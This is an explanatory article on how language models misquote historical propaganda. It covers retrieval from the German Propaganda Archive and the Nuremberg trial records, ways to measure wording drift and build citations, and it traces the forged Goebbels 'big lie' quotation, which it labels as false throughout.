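# Quoting propaganda exactly: retrieval from digitised archives and trial records

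## From archive document to quoted text: the steps and where wording changes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People use these models to look up historical quotations, including propaganda, such as what Joseph Goebbels, Nazi Germany's propaganda minister, said at a rally or what Hitler wrote about lying. The models often answer with a plausible sentence in quotation marks that the person never said or wrote.

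One remedy is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection for relevant text and gives it to the model before the model answers, so that the answer can quote and cite a document. Good collections exist for Nazi propaganda and the crimes around it. The German Propaganda Archive, which the American scholar Randall Bytwerk runs, holds English translations of speeches, articles and posters. The Avalon Project at Yale Law School publishes legal and diplomatic documents, and several libraries have put records of the Nuremberg trials online.

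Exact wording matters more here than in most factual questions because historians study the words themselves. Nazi officials wrote "special treatment" when they meant killing. A paraphrase that says "killing" gets the fact right but loses the evidence of how officials wrote about it. A softened paraphrase makes the speaker sound milder than he was. Holocaust deniers benefit from any of these errors, because one quotation they can show to be false gives them an excuse to dismiss the genuine ones beside it.

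### Quoting from memory

A model without retrieval has no document to quote from. It has billions of parameters, which are numbers that a training program has adjusted so that the words that came next in the training text get a high probability. To produce a quotation, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. This process also produces the quotation marks, and no step in it compares the quotation with a source.

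*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a test in which a model gave the true continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0. The versions within five edits of the true text had a combined probability of 0.863, and one of them, a single edit away from Fitzgerald's wording, had a probability of 0.628. Training had clearly left a trace of the passage, but anyone who asked for it would most likely have got a slightly altered version.

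Models often reproduce famous texts correctly, mostly because those texts are repeated in the training data. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data a set number of times, then compared the probabilities that the trained model gave to the two. The model could prefer the inserted wording after as few as four copies. Preferring a wording falls far short of reciting it, but with enough copies a model can do that too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also tested models on books published after the models were released, which they should not have been able to recite. The passages they could reproduce were quotations from older sources: a line from a 1962 speech by Malcolm X, a verse of Deuteronomy in the King James Version, and a passage from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

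Larger models also predict the wording of widely copied texts more accurately. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models predict the next word in 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Accuracy rose so regularly with size that it could be used to estimate the parameter count of all 19 open models in the calibration set to within a factor of two.

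Propaganda mostly lacks this advantage. A few slogans circulate as widely as scripture, but a sentence from the middle of a 1941 newspaper article does not. Copies in English are also divided among several translations, so they are less likely to fix one wording. Repetition fixes the wording of forgeries just as well. Randall Bytwerk's page *False Nazi Quotations* (last edited in 2026) reports that one invented Goebbels quotation appears on about 14,000 web pages.

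Scripture is a useful stand-in for testing this because the text is fixed and experts can check every word. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six models 251 religious questions in Arabic and requested evidence from the Qur'an and the hadiths, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet. Specialists in Islamic studies then marked each quotation as correct or incorrect. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, produced 797 supposed verses, of which 4.77% were correct. ALLaM-7B, a model for Arabic, got 84.06% right. Every model did worse on hadiths, which are a much larger and less uniform body of text.

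Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, found that the best commercial models they tried matched up to 69% of verses exactly, while most small open models matched less than 1%. Newer models may well do better. But the Quran is one of the most copied books in the world, so 69% is not an encouraging figure for quoting less widely copied texts, such as a paragraph by Goebbels.

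Errors from memory also tend to mix true and false details, which makes them hard to spot. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references to computer science papers, with instructions to leave uncertain fields blank, and checked the results by hand. Fifteen were right in every detail, 68 attached some false details to a real paper, and 17 matched no known paper. Near-verbatim recall appeared only for papers with about 1,200 citations or more.

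### Retrieval, step by step

If a user asks what Goebbels said about truth at the 1933 Nuremberg rally, and the system can search the German Propaganda Archive, most of the work happens before the model writes anything.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, usually between a few sentences and a page long, and stores each one with details such as its title, date and web address. If a passage begins one sentence too late, it may lose the words "our enemies claim that", and the claims that follow then read as the speaker's own opinion.

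The system then searches the passages in one of two common ways. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, with more weight on rare words, so that "Nuremberg" counts for more than "said". It works well for a phrase the user already knows, but badly when the question and the document use different vocabulary. Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about honesty can therefore find a passage about truth. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The system usually compares two arrows *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

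A measure of closeness in meaning can miss differences in wording, which is a real weakness for quotations. One reference Niimi collected had fabricated co-authors, the wrong journal, and the wrong volume and page range, yet its cosine similarity to the genuine reference was 0.798.

The system next ranks the candidates by score, sometimes has a slower model compare the best ones with the question again, and keeps the top few. It adds these to the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the instructions and the user's question. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, built a very simple version. They embedded a quotation, found the five most similar quotations in the collection, and appended all five to the prompt with their authors and similarity scores. A search of this kind returns five results even when the collection doesn't contain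 an answer. To make their retrieval test harder and more realistic, Mubarak and colleagues included questions that neither of the test's two sources could answer, for which the correct result was an empty list. A system that gets an empty list should abstain by telling the user it has no source for the words.

Once the passages are in the prompt, the model still generates its answer one likely token at a time. A passage makes its own wording far more likely, but ordinary retrieval does not force the model to copy it, as some systems do. In the scripture test, a version of Google's Gemma-2 got 65.33% of its verses right from memory and 82.01% with retrieval. The comparison is a little unfair in both directions, because with retrieval the model wrote answers almost five times as long and quoted three times as many verses. Still, nearly one verse in five was wrong even with the authentic text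 available to the system. The published counts do not separate cases where the search missed the verse from those where the model had the verse and changed it.

Designers have to build citation as a further step. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that standard retrieval supplies no references by itself, so the system has to carry each passage's label through to the answer. Of the 134 papers they surveyed, 75% dealt with citing evidence and only 13% with quoting it. Most cited a whole document or paragraph, so the reader has to search for the sentence.

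Information can drop out even at this late stage. Berman and colleagues asked models to summarise the context of a quotation, using prompts that already included the author's name. In their dataset balanced by race and gender, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name in about 4% of cases, and Llama-4 Maverick in 15 to 26%, depending on the group of authors. The prompts did not ask for a name, so these are not plain errors, but a user who wanted to know where a line came from would still not have found out.

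### What happens to the words before the search

At best, retrieval returns the text as the archive holds it. Historians call the documented history of that text its provenance, which covers who recorded it, when, and through which copies, editions and translations it reached the reader. For example, Goebbels used the line "The truth is always stronger than the lie" in his 1933 rally speech on propaganda. In 1940 the Nazis quoted it on one of the weekly posters they displayed throughout Germany. Bytwerk gives it in English on his website, and a model that quotes it today is the latest in this series of sources.

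A quotation starts as speech or print. A newspaper article is a fixed text from the beginning, but a speaker may leave his script within a minute, so that the typescript no longer matches the spoken words. Someone then makes a record of the speech. A sound recording keeps the words if the equipment works. Stenographers mishear words and tidy up grammar, and newspapers under a dictatorship print the version the ministry wants. A listener who writes notes that evening will keep the gist but lose most of the wording.

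Editors then choose between versions, cut text, modernise spelling and write introductions. Even the introduction can be misquoted as the words of the original author. For example, a remark on the unimportance of truth that circulates as Goebbels's own is the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper's summary, from his introduction to Goebbels's 1945 diaries.

Translation replaces every word, and two competent translators can differ in half their choices without either making a mistake. An English quotation from a German speech can therefore be verbatim only with respect to a named translation. Sometimes the German wording is itself a translation from English. One German website, for example, labels its version of a forged Goebbels quotation as retranslated from English.

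A paper document must be turned into machine-readable text before it can be searched. A typist can do this but may skip a line. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts a page image (a photograph or scan of the document) into text, and the number of errors depends heavily on the print and the scan. Fraktur, the old German blackletter type, is well known for causing errors because several of its letters look alike. Even one missing letter can change the meaning of a sentence. For example, if the software drops the *k* from *kein*, the German for "no", the text will read *ein*, "a".

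The last step is the web page, where a site owner may correct the text without notice or leave out the footnotes. Software that prepares pages for retrieval also tends to strip out the indents and typefaces that help readers tell a document from the commentary on it. *False Nazi Quotations*, for example, prints each fake quotation in full next to the explanation that it is fake. If the page is split between the two, the system will retrieve a forgery with the archive's address attached and no explanation.

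### Four ways for a quotation to fail

The most blatant failure is invented text, which appears in no source. One example is the sentence praising full gun registration that circulates under Hitler's name. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) warns that a model may produce such statements fluently and with high apparent certainty, so tone does not help identify them.

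Altered wording is a different fault, in which the quotation departs from a real source. The near miss from *The Great Gatsby* is an example.

A quotation can also have the right words but the wrong speaker or source. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records an answer that quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" and cited it as Qur'an 2:62 instead of 2:256. The line about reaching for a revolver at the word "culture", which people attribute to Hermann Göring, comes from a play by Hanns Johst. When Berman and colleagues asked models to name the author of a quotation without retrieval, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right in roughly 21 to 27% of cases, and accuracy rose with the author's fame.

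Finally, cutting a quotation or putting it in a new context can change its meaning, even when the words and the speaker are correct. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler accuses Jews of using the "big lie" technique, but people regularly quote the passage as if he were recommending it.

For the second edition of the scripture test, IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* similarly lists citations that are misquoted, altered, misattributed or fabricated. The distinctions matter because no single check covers all of them. A string match, which tests mechanically whether a sequence of characters occurs in a source text, will expose invented and altered wording. It will miss a genuine sentence that has lost its context and, if it checks only the words, Johst's line under Göring's name. Those are failures of fidelity in the wider sense, because the answer misrepresents its source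 even though every word is correct.

### Measuring paraphrase drift

Altered wording is the one failure that lends itself to counting. Paraphrase drift is the change of wording between a source and the text that someone presents as a quotation from it. A simple measure starts from the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) uses the same count in a test of what a model has memorised. Dividing by the length of the source gives

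drift = word edits ÷ words in the source

with capitals and punctuation left aside. A verbatim quotation has a drift of 0. For invented text the measure has no meaning, since there is no source to divide by.

The poster line "The truth is always stronger than the lie" has eight words. If a model answers "Truth is always stronger than lies", it has deleted "the" twice and replaced "lie" with "lies". Those three edits give a drift of 3/8, or 0.375. If the model answers "The truth is never stronger than the lie", it has made one edit, replacing "always" with "never", and the drift is 1/8, or 0.125.

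By this measure the first answer is three times as bad as the second, but it keeps the sense of the line. A different translator might well have written it, since German often puts an article before an abstract noun where English has none. The second answer has Goebbels deny what he was claiming. The measure can show that a supposed quotation is not verbatim, but someone has to read the quotation to judge how much harm the change does.

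The same error also scores lower in a longer extract. Swapping "never" for "always" in 800 words produces a drift of 0.00125, which any tolerant threshold would let through. Graders who look only at substance are tolerant by design. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a test for historical revisionism in models, instructs graders not to fail an answer automatically for slight wording differences. That is reasonable for a test of revisionism, but a model could pass with small errors in every quotation.

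The scripture researchers faced the same choice. Their task page, *subtask 1*, lists word error rate, the same drift measure under another name, as the score for corrected quotations. In the published task, Mubarak and colleagues instead used strict accuracy, where one wrong word makes the whole quotation count as wrong. They reasoned that a single omitted word or altered vowel mark can substantially change a verse's meaning.

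## The German Propaganda Archive and the false Goebbels quotation on the big lie

Anyone building a system to quote Goebbels in English would probably start with the German Propaganda Archive, because it is free, large and mostly the work of one specialist, Randall Bytwerk. He taught communication at Calvin University from 1985 to 2014, and the site grew out of translations he had made for his students. According to the archive's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers propaganda from both Nazi Germany and communist East Germany. Besides texts addressed to ordinary citizens, it has material written for propagandists, which Bytwerk includes because it gives an idea of the strategy behind the public texts.

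The archive does not hold the German texts, because Bytwerk works mainly for people who do not read German and adding the originals would take him a lot more effort. He gives source data for each item, so a reader can order the original through a library or look for it on Google Books or the Internet Archive. He also leaves out most of Hitler's speeches, since Max Domarus's four-volume edition already has most of them in English. The absence of a Hitler speech from the site's search results is therefore almost no evidence that he did not give it.

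The choice of texts can also mislead in smaller ways. The German Propaganda Archive's list *Nazi Propaganda by Joseph Goebbels*, in a copy from 2008 or later, has two entries for Goebbels's most famous speech, on total war. The printed version was on the site, but for the spoken version Bytwerk referred readers to one of his own books. A system that searched those pages for the speech Goebbels gave on 18 February 1943 would therefore have found the version the Nazis printed rather than the one he delivered.

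Teachers and students may reproduce the material for their courses without asking. Bytwerk asks everyone else to link to a page instead of copying it to their own site, and reproducing the material for a larger audience requires his permission. Quoting a sentence with a link is close to what he asks for, but the makers of a public product that stores copies of every page for searching would be wise to write to him first.

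The pages are also split between two servers. The FAQ and the Goebbels articles have addresses at Calvin University, while *False Nazi Quotations*, Bytwerk's page on forgeries, has an address under his own name. Other writers link to the second server too, including the International Churchill Society (2013), which sends readers there for Nazi propaganda about Churchill. If a developer limits a search to the university's address, the search may miss the page on forgeries.

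If the system copies a sentence from the site exactly, the citation is good evidence that a competent scholar translated a particular German text that way, but it can't show which German words Goebbels chose. If an argument depends on a single word, such as whether he wrote "lie" or "untruth", someone has to check the German.

### A quotation with no source

Bytwerk began working on the big-lie quotation after receiving an e-mail from someone trying to trace it. The passage opens with "If you tell a lie big enough", continues with the claim that the state must repress dissent to keep the lie going, and ends by calling truth "the greatest enemy of the State". Bytwerk had read a great deal of Goebbels, and the passage did not sound right to him. He looked hard for a source and found none, although tens of thousands of web pages already quoted it.

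Bytwerk and a colleague, Quentin Schultze, then tracked the false quotation's spread. Bytwerk reported in *An Outline of the Problem* (2012) that in December 2011 it appeared on 500,000 web pages and in twenty published books, most of them from vanity presses. His Google search in April 2025 found 14,000 pages, and he also reported hundreds of books. The drop in web pages probably reflects how search engines estimate their results more than people giving up the quotation, so neither page count deserves much weight. Both times, he reported that no one ever cites a source for it.

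The mistakes in the attributions suggest that people copy the passage from one another. A fair number of pages credit "Joseph M. Goebbels", although M was not his middle initial, and one book credits "Joseph Goebbel". In an article on the wider problem of unsourced quotations online, *Plausible Quotations and Reverse Credibility in Online Vernacular Communities* (2012), the two men also point out that editors and librarians no longer check such material before it reaches readers.

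According to a reply under Bytwerk's blog post, evidently by one of the two researchers, the earliest uses they could find were in two internet sources from 2002, neither of which named an original. The researchers contacted one of the people responsible, who did not know where he had got the quotation.

Similar but shorter sayings are much older. Citas.in's *Frases de Joseph Goebbels*, a page on a Spanish quotation site, lists "If you repeat a lie often enough, people will believe it" as misattributed, and traces the attribution to a 1946 publication of the US House Committee on Un-American Activities. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Joseph Goebbels* quotes a wartime psychological profile of Hitler by the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency. The profile lists Hitler's "primary rules", including that people believe a big lie sooner than a little one and will eventually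 believe it if they hear it often enough. British journalists were using the phrase "big lie" against Goebbels by 1942, when Papers Past's *The Big Lie*, a newspaper item, quoted the *Yorkshire Post* mocking him for ordering restaurant customers to listen to the war news in silence.

So the first sentence of the forgery closely resembles what Germany's enemies wrote about Nazi methods. Bytwerk and Schultze never found out who added the rest or who attributed it all to Goebbels.

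Bytwerk's other reason for rejecting the passage is that Goebbels always insisted in public that propaganda had to be truthful. He argues that only a poor propagandist would announce that he was going to lie. Newspapers of the time support Bytwerk's account of Goebbels's public position. In November 1939 the United Press Association's *We Give Only the Naked Truth*, whose headline presents Goebbels as claiming to tell only the truth, reported him telling the Hitler Youth that he was not too shy to use propaganda, even tendentious propaganda.

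This argument works if the quotation is supposed to come from a speech or an article. It is weaker for a private remark, where Goebbels had less reason to appear truthful, and Bytwerk admits that he hasn't read everything Goebbels wrote. The missing source and the late first appearance are stronger evidence, because a real quotation repeated on half a million pages ought to have an original somewhere. When a reader of the blog asked for proof, the reply was that nobody can prove a negative, but that Goebbels was "extraordinarily unlikely" to have said it. A system that relies on Bytwerk should report that degree of confidence.

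Bytwerk is less sure about "What luck for rulers that men do not think", which more than 6,000 web pages attribute to Hitler. He reports that it is in neither *Mein Kampf* nor Domarus's edition of Hitler's speeches. Several of the pages cite a book, but that book gives no original source. He thinks the line is a fabrication but says he is still investigating, so calling it "proven false" would overstate his finding.

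Trevor-Roper's introduction to the diaries is the source of another of the seven entries on Bytwerk's list. His summary of Goebbels's thinking ends with "Truth was unimportant and entirely subordinate to tactics and psychology." The past tense suggests that Goebbels did not write this, since a man describing his own method would more naturally write "is". IMDb, the film database, lists the summary among Goebbels's quotations. A string match would wrongly seem to confirm that attribution, because the words do occur in a book subtitled *The Diaries of Joseph Goebbels*.

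### What Goebbels and Hitler wrote about big lies

Goebbels did write about big lies in *Churchill's Lie Factory*, an article dated 12 January 1941. Goebbels (1941) accused Churchill of admitting only the losses he couldn't deny, halving them, and doubling or tripling Germany's. He wrote that the English follow the principle that when one lies, "one should lie big, and stick ...", even at the risk of looking ridiculous. He also said that one should not, as a rule, reveal one's secrets. Bytwerk takes this as a hint that Goebbels would hardly have publicised the technique if he used it himself.

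In the same article, Goebbels claimed that Churchill repeats his lies "until he himself believes them". A longer version of the saying, from 1946, ends similarly, saying that you will even come to believe the lie yourself. This version might be a garbled memory of the article, with the accusation turned into advice, but the resemblance is only suggestive.

The same reversal can happen with the genuine text. If a model writes that Goebbels believed "one should lie big, and stick to it", it quotes his words accurately from a real source but presents his accusation against his enemies as his own advice. In a note above the translation, Bytwerk adds that Goebbels preferred the truth, or the useful part of it, to outright lies, but was quite capable of doing what he accused Churchill of. This is a historian's judgement about Goebbels's conduct, so an answer should credit it to Bytwerk.

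Hitler's better-known accusation against Jews is in volume 1, chapter 10 of *Mein Kampf*. He was arguing about who was to blame for Germany's defeat in the First World War, and according to Bytwerk he meant the Jews in the Vienna press. He reasoned that ordinary people tell small lies but would be ashamed to tell enormous ones, so they can't imagine anyone else doing it.

Part of the confusion comes from Hitler's own wording. He calls the principle "sound" in Ralph Manheim's translation and "quite true in itself" in James Murphy's. The passage supports the claim that Hitler thought big lies worked, but not the further claim that he was telling his followers to use them, whatever he did in practice.

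The passage is also easy to cut in a misleading place. Manheim's sentence refers to the accused only as "they", so Bytwerk adds "the Jews" in brackets. Murphy's sentence begins "All this was inspired by the principle", where "this" refers to the accusation in the preceding sentences. If software starts a new passage at that sentence, the model receives a general theory of lying attributed to Hitler, with no indication of whom he was attacking.

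### One question, three systems

A user might ask for Goebbels's exact words about telling a big lie, with a source. The text of the relevant pages roughly indicates what different systems would find, though a real product might rank those pages differently.

A system that searches the open web would find the forgery repeatedly. Daily Kos' *The Big Lie Propaganda Principle 1*, a 2019 political blog post, gives the whole passage under Goebbels's name. An older version of the Jewish Virtual Library's *Joseph Goebbels* did the same, citing only the quotation site Thinkexist.com. The library's later page still opens with the passage, under a heading that names Goebbels. A note that there seems to be no evidence for it comes in the next paragraph, so splitting the page between the two would leave the forgery under a respectable library's name without that note.

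Shmoop's *Misquote Quotes*, a page on a study-guide site, lists the source of the first sentence as "Misquote" and the speaker as Joseph Goebbels. Software that keeps the speaker and drops the source would record a false attribution, even though the page labels it as false. The explanation below adds an error by claiming that Goebbels was talking about the English, which is true of the 1941 article but not of the forged sentence.

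Some pages correct the error. EBSCO, which publishes reference works, describes the attribution as a rumour. But a model that relies on the number of pages on each side will probably treat the false quotation as genuine, because copies of one unsourced passage look like many independent sources.

Limiting the search to the archive removes most of this. The rest depends on which of the two servers the index covers. If it covers both, the best match for the question is likely to be *False Nazi Quotations*, which contains the full forgery. A model that receives the heading and the surrounding paragraphs should answer correctly. Storing the page's title with every passage would also help, because even a badly cut extract would then include the words "False Nazi Quotations".

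If the system searches only the university's pages, it should find "Churchill's Lie Factory" and could quote a genuine sentence from it. The model could still reverse the meaning by presenting Goebbels's accusation as his own advice. If the user asks for the forged wording, the search will probably return the same article because its meaning is similar, and the model will have to detect that the article does not contain the requested words.

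The designer could then add a string match, so that the system shows a quotation only if its exact characters occur on a retrieved page. This would block newly invented sentences but not the forgery, because Bytwerk had to quote it in order to refute it, and its eighteen-word first sentence appears verbatim on his page.

The full passage fails a strict match only because Bytwerk's page has "economic and or military" where most other copies have "and/or". Most designers would have the software ignore punctuation, and the whole forgery would then match.

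Strict matching can also reject a genuine quotation. On his page of forgeries, Bytwerk quotes the 1941 article as "One should not as a rule reveal", but his translation of the article has commas around "as a rule". A strict match against the translation would therefore reject his quotation. The first sentence of the forgery, however, would pass a strict match against the forgeries page, because the page quotes it to expose it as false.

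A reader would also catch the forgery by asking who is speaking at that point on the page and whether the page names a dated original. The answers for four of these pages follow.

| Page | Do the words match? | Who is speaking? | Is there a dated original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False Nazi Quotations* | Yes | Bytwerk, giving an example of a forgery | No |
| Jewish Virtual Library, older page | Yes | Goebbels, according to another quotation site | No |
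| Shmoop | Yes, first sentence | Goebbels, but with the source "Misquote" | No |
| Goebbels, "Churchill's Lie Factory" | Yes, for "lie big" | Goebbels, accusing the English | Yes, 12 January 1941 |

Fairly simple software could apply the check to this archive. Bytwerk puts his own comments in a paragraph marked "Background" and gives the German original in a line marked "The source". The title and the author's name follow, and then the translated text. A program could attribute a quotation to Goebbels only if it comes after the line "by Joseph Goebbels" on a page with a source line. *False Nazi Quotations* has neither line, so nothing on it would count as a Goebbels text. The rule would also keep the program from attributing Bytwerk's background notes to Goebbels.

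It would still miss quotations inside quotations. Three weeks after the lie-factory article, Goebbels published another attack on Churchill, which opens with a brutal remark about killing Boer parents to teach their children respect. Goebbels credits the remark to a correspondent of the *Morning Post*, then identifies the correspondent as Churchill. A user looking for Churchill's views on the Boer War could receive it as a Churchill quotation, from a real archive page with full source data. The page shows only that Goebbels attributed the remark to Churchill, without giving the newspaper's date.

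Naming a source also doesn't prove that a quotation is real. According to Bytwerk, people who circulate the false Hitler quotation on gun registration sometimes cite invented sources. For a claim that matters, someone has to find the words in the original.

### The same sentence by two translators

Two genuine quotations of the same German sentence can differ in English because they come from different translations. Bytwerk quotes Manheim's translation of the *Mein Kampf* passage, in which the masses "more easily fall victim to a big lie than to a little one". SourceWatch's *Big lie* uses Murphy's, in which they "more readily fall victims to the big lie than the small lie".

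With Manheim's thirteen words as the source, Murphy's version takes seven edits. "Easily" becomes "readily", "victim" becomes "victims", and "a" becomes "the" twice. One "to" disappears, and "little one" becomes "small lie", which counts as two edits. The drift is

7 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.54

The translations differ more a few words later. Manheim writes that people "would be ashamed of lies that were too big", and Murphy that they "would be ashamed to resort to large-scale falsehoods". Only the first three words match. Changing one phrase into the other takes six word edits, which over Manheim's nine words gives a drift of about 0.67.

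Neither translator has changed the argument. By the same measure, swapping "never" for "always" in the eight-word poster line reversed the meaning but gave a drift of only 0.125. A tolerance loose enough to accept Murphy as a match for Manheim would let almost any distortion through, so the checker needs the translation the answer cites. If the collection holds only Manheim, an exact quotation from Murphy will fail, and the system should report that it could not check that translation.

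A model working from memory may also blend the two translations. "More easily fall victims to the big lie than to a small one" would be a reasonable rendering of the German, but a reader who looked for it in either book would not find it, and might start to doubt that Hitler wrote anything of the kind.

A historian who wants to know whether Hitler used "the big lie" as the name of a technique needs to check the German, because the English translations give different impressions. Murphy writes "the big lie", which sounds like a fixed term, while Manheim writes "a big lie" or "the magnitude of a lie".

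Even when a source names the translator, the wording may not be the translator's. Montclair State University's course page *Public Relations, Propaganda, "The Big Lie"* breaks Murphy's long sentence into shorter ones and changes the words that connect them. His "and thus in the primitive simplicity of their minds" becomes "So in the primitive simplicity of their minds", and a later clause gets a new opening, "This is because". The changes are harmless for teaching, but a system that used this page as its copy of Murphy would attribute the teacher's wording to him.

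### Two English wordings of the Goebbels sentence

The sentence from "Churchill's Lie Factory" also circulates in two English versions. In the archive's version, the English believe that when one lies, "one should lie big, and stick to it". Quotewise, a quotation site that draws on Wikiquote, has "it should be a big lie, and one should stick to it" and cites the same German article. The two mean the same thing, but turning the archive's eight-word clause into Quotewise's takes six word edits, a drift of 0.75.

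Both cite the same German pages, so the quotation sites may have kept an earlier version of a translation that Bytwerk later revised, but the surviving copies don't confirm this. The page already had "one should lie big" in the copy from 2008 or later, and still had it in April 2024 at an older university address, where the source line names Goebbels's *Aus Churchills Lügenfabrik* (1941). The current version, which Bytwerk last edited on 13 April 2026, has it too.

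An earlier version of the page may have been different, since its copyright date is 1998 and about ten years are unaccounted for. All three copies of the article have commas around "as a rule", but the Quotewise text and Bytwerk's own quotation on his page of forgeries don't. This is a small clue that both quotations could come from an early version without commas, but it's just as possible that somebody reworded the sentence on a quotation site. A copy of the archive's page from before 2008 would probably settle the question. Until one is found, a system should quote the version it can check and leave the other's origin open.

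Goebbels's original German might explain why the archive's English version sounds so natural. According to Barry Popik's *If you are going to tell a lie, tell a big one*, a history of the expression, the advice to tell a big lie appeared in print by 1888, and "If you tell a lie, tell a big one and stick to it" was already a "schoolboy maxim" in 1892. Bytwerk's translation alone doesn't show whether Goebbels was alluding to an English saying, which would suit an attack on the English, or whether the familiar phrase occurred to Bytwerk as he translated.

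### A citation that names the translator

A citation to an archive page should let the reader find the German text and also the exact English that the system copied. For the Churchill article, Bytwerk's source line supplies most of what it needs:

"Aus Churchills Lügenfabrik" by Joseph Goebbels, dated 12 January 1941, appears in *Die Zeit ohne Beispiel* (Munich: Zentralverlag der NSDAP, 1941), pp. 364–369. The German Propaganda Archive has Randall Bytwerk's English translation, "Churchill's Lie Factory", on a page last edited on 13 April 2026.

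The German book collects articles and speeches that Goebbels had already published or delivered. The page doesn't name the newspaper or magazine where this article first appeared, so readers can use the citation to check the wording only against the book. They can't tell from the archive or the citation whether Goebbels or an editor changed the wording for the book.

The editing date belongs there because the English changes. Bytwerk's translation has "The wheel of history can not be held back" in the copies from 2008 and 2024, but the current page has "cannot". A strict match would treat an accurate quotation from the older page as an error. The current page is also missing the closing quotation mark after the German title in its source line, which was present in the 2024 copy. Software that uses quotation marks to pick out the title could include the name of the book as well. Bytwerk updated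 the site's code in 2025 and warns in the FAQ that updating always seems to bring errors, so a system should keep a dated copy of the text it quotes, if it has permission to store one.

Source lines on the site also vary in detail. For "Missed Opportunities", a June 1940 article, the archive's 2008 copy names the book but gives no page numbers. A model that has just written a complete citation for one article may invent the missing page numbers for the next, so the program that assembles the citation should omit any that the archive doesn't give.

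Readers need the translator's name to find the passage in *Mein Kampf*, because it is on page 231 of Manheim's translation and page 134 of Murphy's. The citation should also give the volume and chapter, which are the same in any complete edition.

Nobody can give such a citation for the forged passage, because it has no title, date or edition. A good answer would tell the user that no source is known and that Bytwerk, who has searched for one, considers the attribution false. It could then quote the 1941 sentence in his translation and explain that Goebbels was accusing the English.

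## The Nuremberg trial records: typed text, page images and document numbers

Unlike the German Propaganda Archive, which depends on one scholar's choice of texts and his translations, the Nuremberg trial records come from courtrooms, where opposing lawyers had good reason to challenge a false document or a bad translation. Thirteen trials took place between 1945 and 1949. The four main Allies held the first, before the International Military Tribunal, and the United States held the other twelve. Prosecutors relied heavily on German documents, including much published propaganda.

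Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, is the obvious defendant to look at. The case against him consisted largely of what he had said and printed. The tribunal convicted him, and he was hanged in October 1946.

### How a newspaper article became an exhibit

Prosecution staff gave each document a code when they prepared it as possible evidence. If a prosecutor offered it in court, it also received an exhibit number. For example, an article from *Der Stürmer* of May 1939 was document D-811 and became exhibit GB-333, one of the British exhibits. The exhibit number links the document to a particular day in court, and the transcript for that day often contains the sentences the prosecutor read out.

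Project Gutenberg, a free library of electronic books, has the printed volume that covers Streicher's cross-examination on 29 April 1946. Lieutenant Colonel Griffith-Jones, for the British prosecution, quoted the last lines of the 1939 article, which called for the killing of the Jews in Russia, and asked whether this advocated murder. Streicher replied that it was another man's private opinion, though he accepted responsibility for it as publisher. He never claimed that the newspaper hadn't printed the words. He said he was seeing another extract for the first time, but he explained its wording instead of denying it. He knew the paper well and had a strong motive to expose a forgery, so his failure to allege one is good evidence that the articles were genuine.

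The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) has film of an earlier session, on 10 January 1946, in which Griffith-Jones reads from *Der Stürmer* while Streicher listens in the dock. Streicher's lawyer, Hans Marx, then questions a book that the prosecution has offered as evidence. No comparable evidence supports the forged Goebbels passage on the big lie.

The document numbers let a reader check individual claims. *Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression* (1946), the American government's published account of the case, gives a number after each claim, such as M-3 for the passage in *Mein Kampf* that praises Streicher. PHDN, a French website about Holocaust denial, has a copy.

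Software that matches document numbers has to allow for differences in format and for errors in the transcript. Harvard writes PS-1965 for a document that the printed volumes would call 1965-PS, and a strict string match would treat the two as different. According to Harvard's entry for Streicher's *Leading Article by Julius Streicher from "Der Stuermer" of September 1936* (1936), the transcript gives the document number as M-7 when the correct number is M-6.

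One number can also cover a very long text. Document 2233-PS is the official diary of Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland. The prosecution quoted from it, and Frank's lawyer submitted a different set of extracts. A citation to 2233-PS without a volume and page would send the reader to the whole diary.

### What the court did not settle

When the tribunal admitted a document, the judges could use it as evidence, but they did not vouch for each word. On 29 April Griffith-Jones submitted a bundle of *Stürmer* extracts, and the presiding judge let him supply the exhibit numbers later. Marx objected that he was seeing some of them for the first time, that Streicher had not written all of them, and that the quoted passages were perhaps out of context. The judge answered that Marx could check the extracts and introduce any passages that explained them.

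This was a real safeguard, but only if the defence had the time and inclination to use it. Streicher kept asking for the whole article, which was reasonable but also let him avoid answering. A system can't judge from an extract whether he needed the context or was evading the question, but it can at least tell the user that the exhibit is an extract.

Authorship needs the same care. Griffith-Jones acknowledged that Streicher had not written the May 1939 article, so it should be attributed to Streicher's newspaper, which published it. Naming Streicher as the author would be wrong, even with the correct words and exhibit number.

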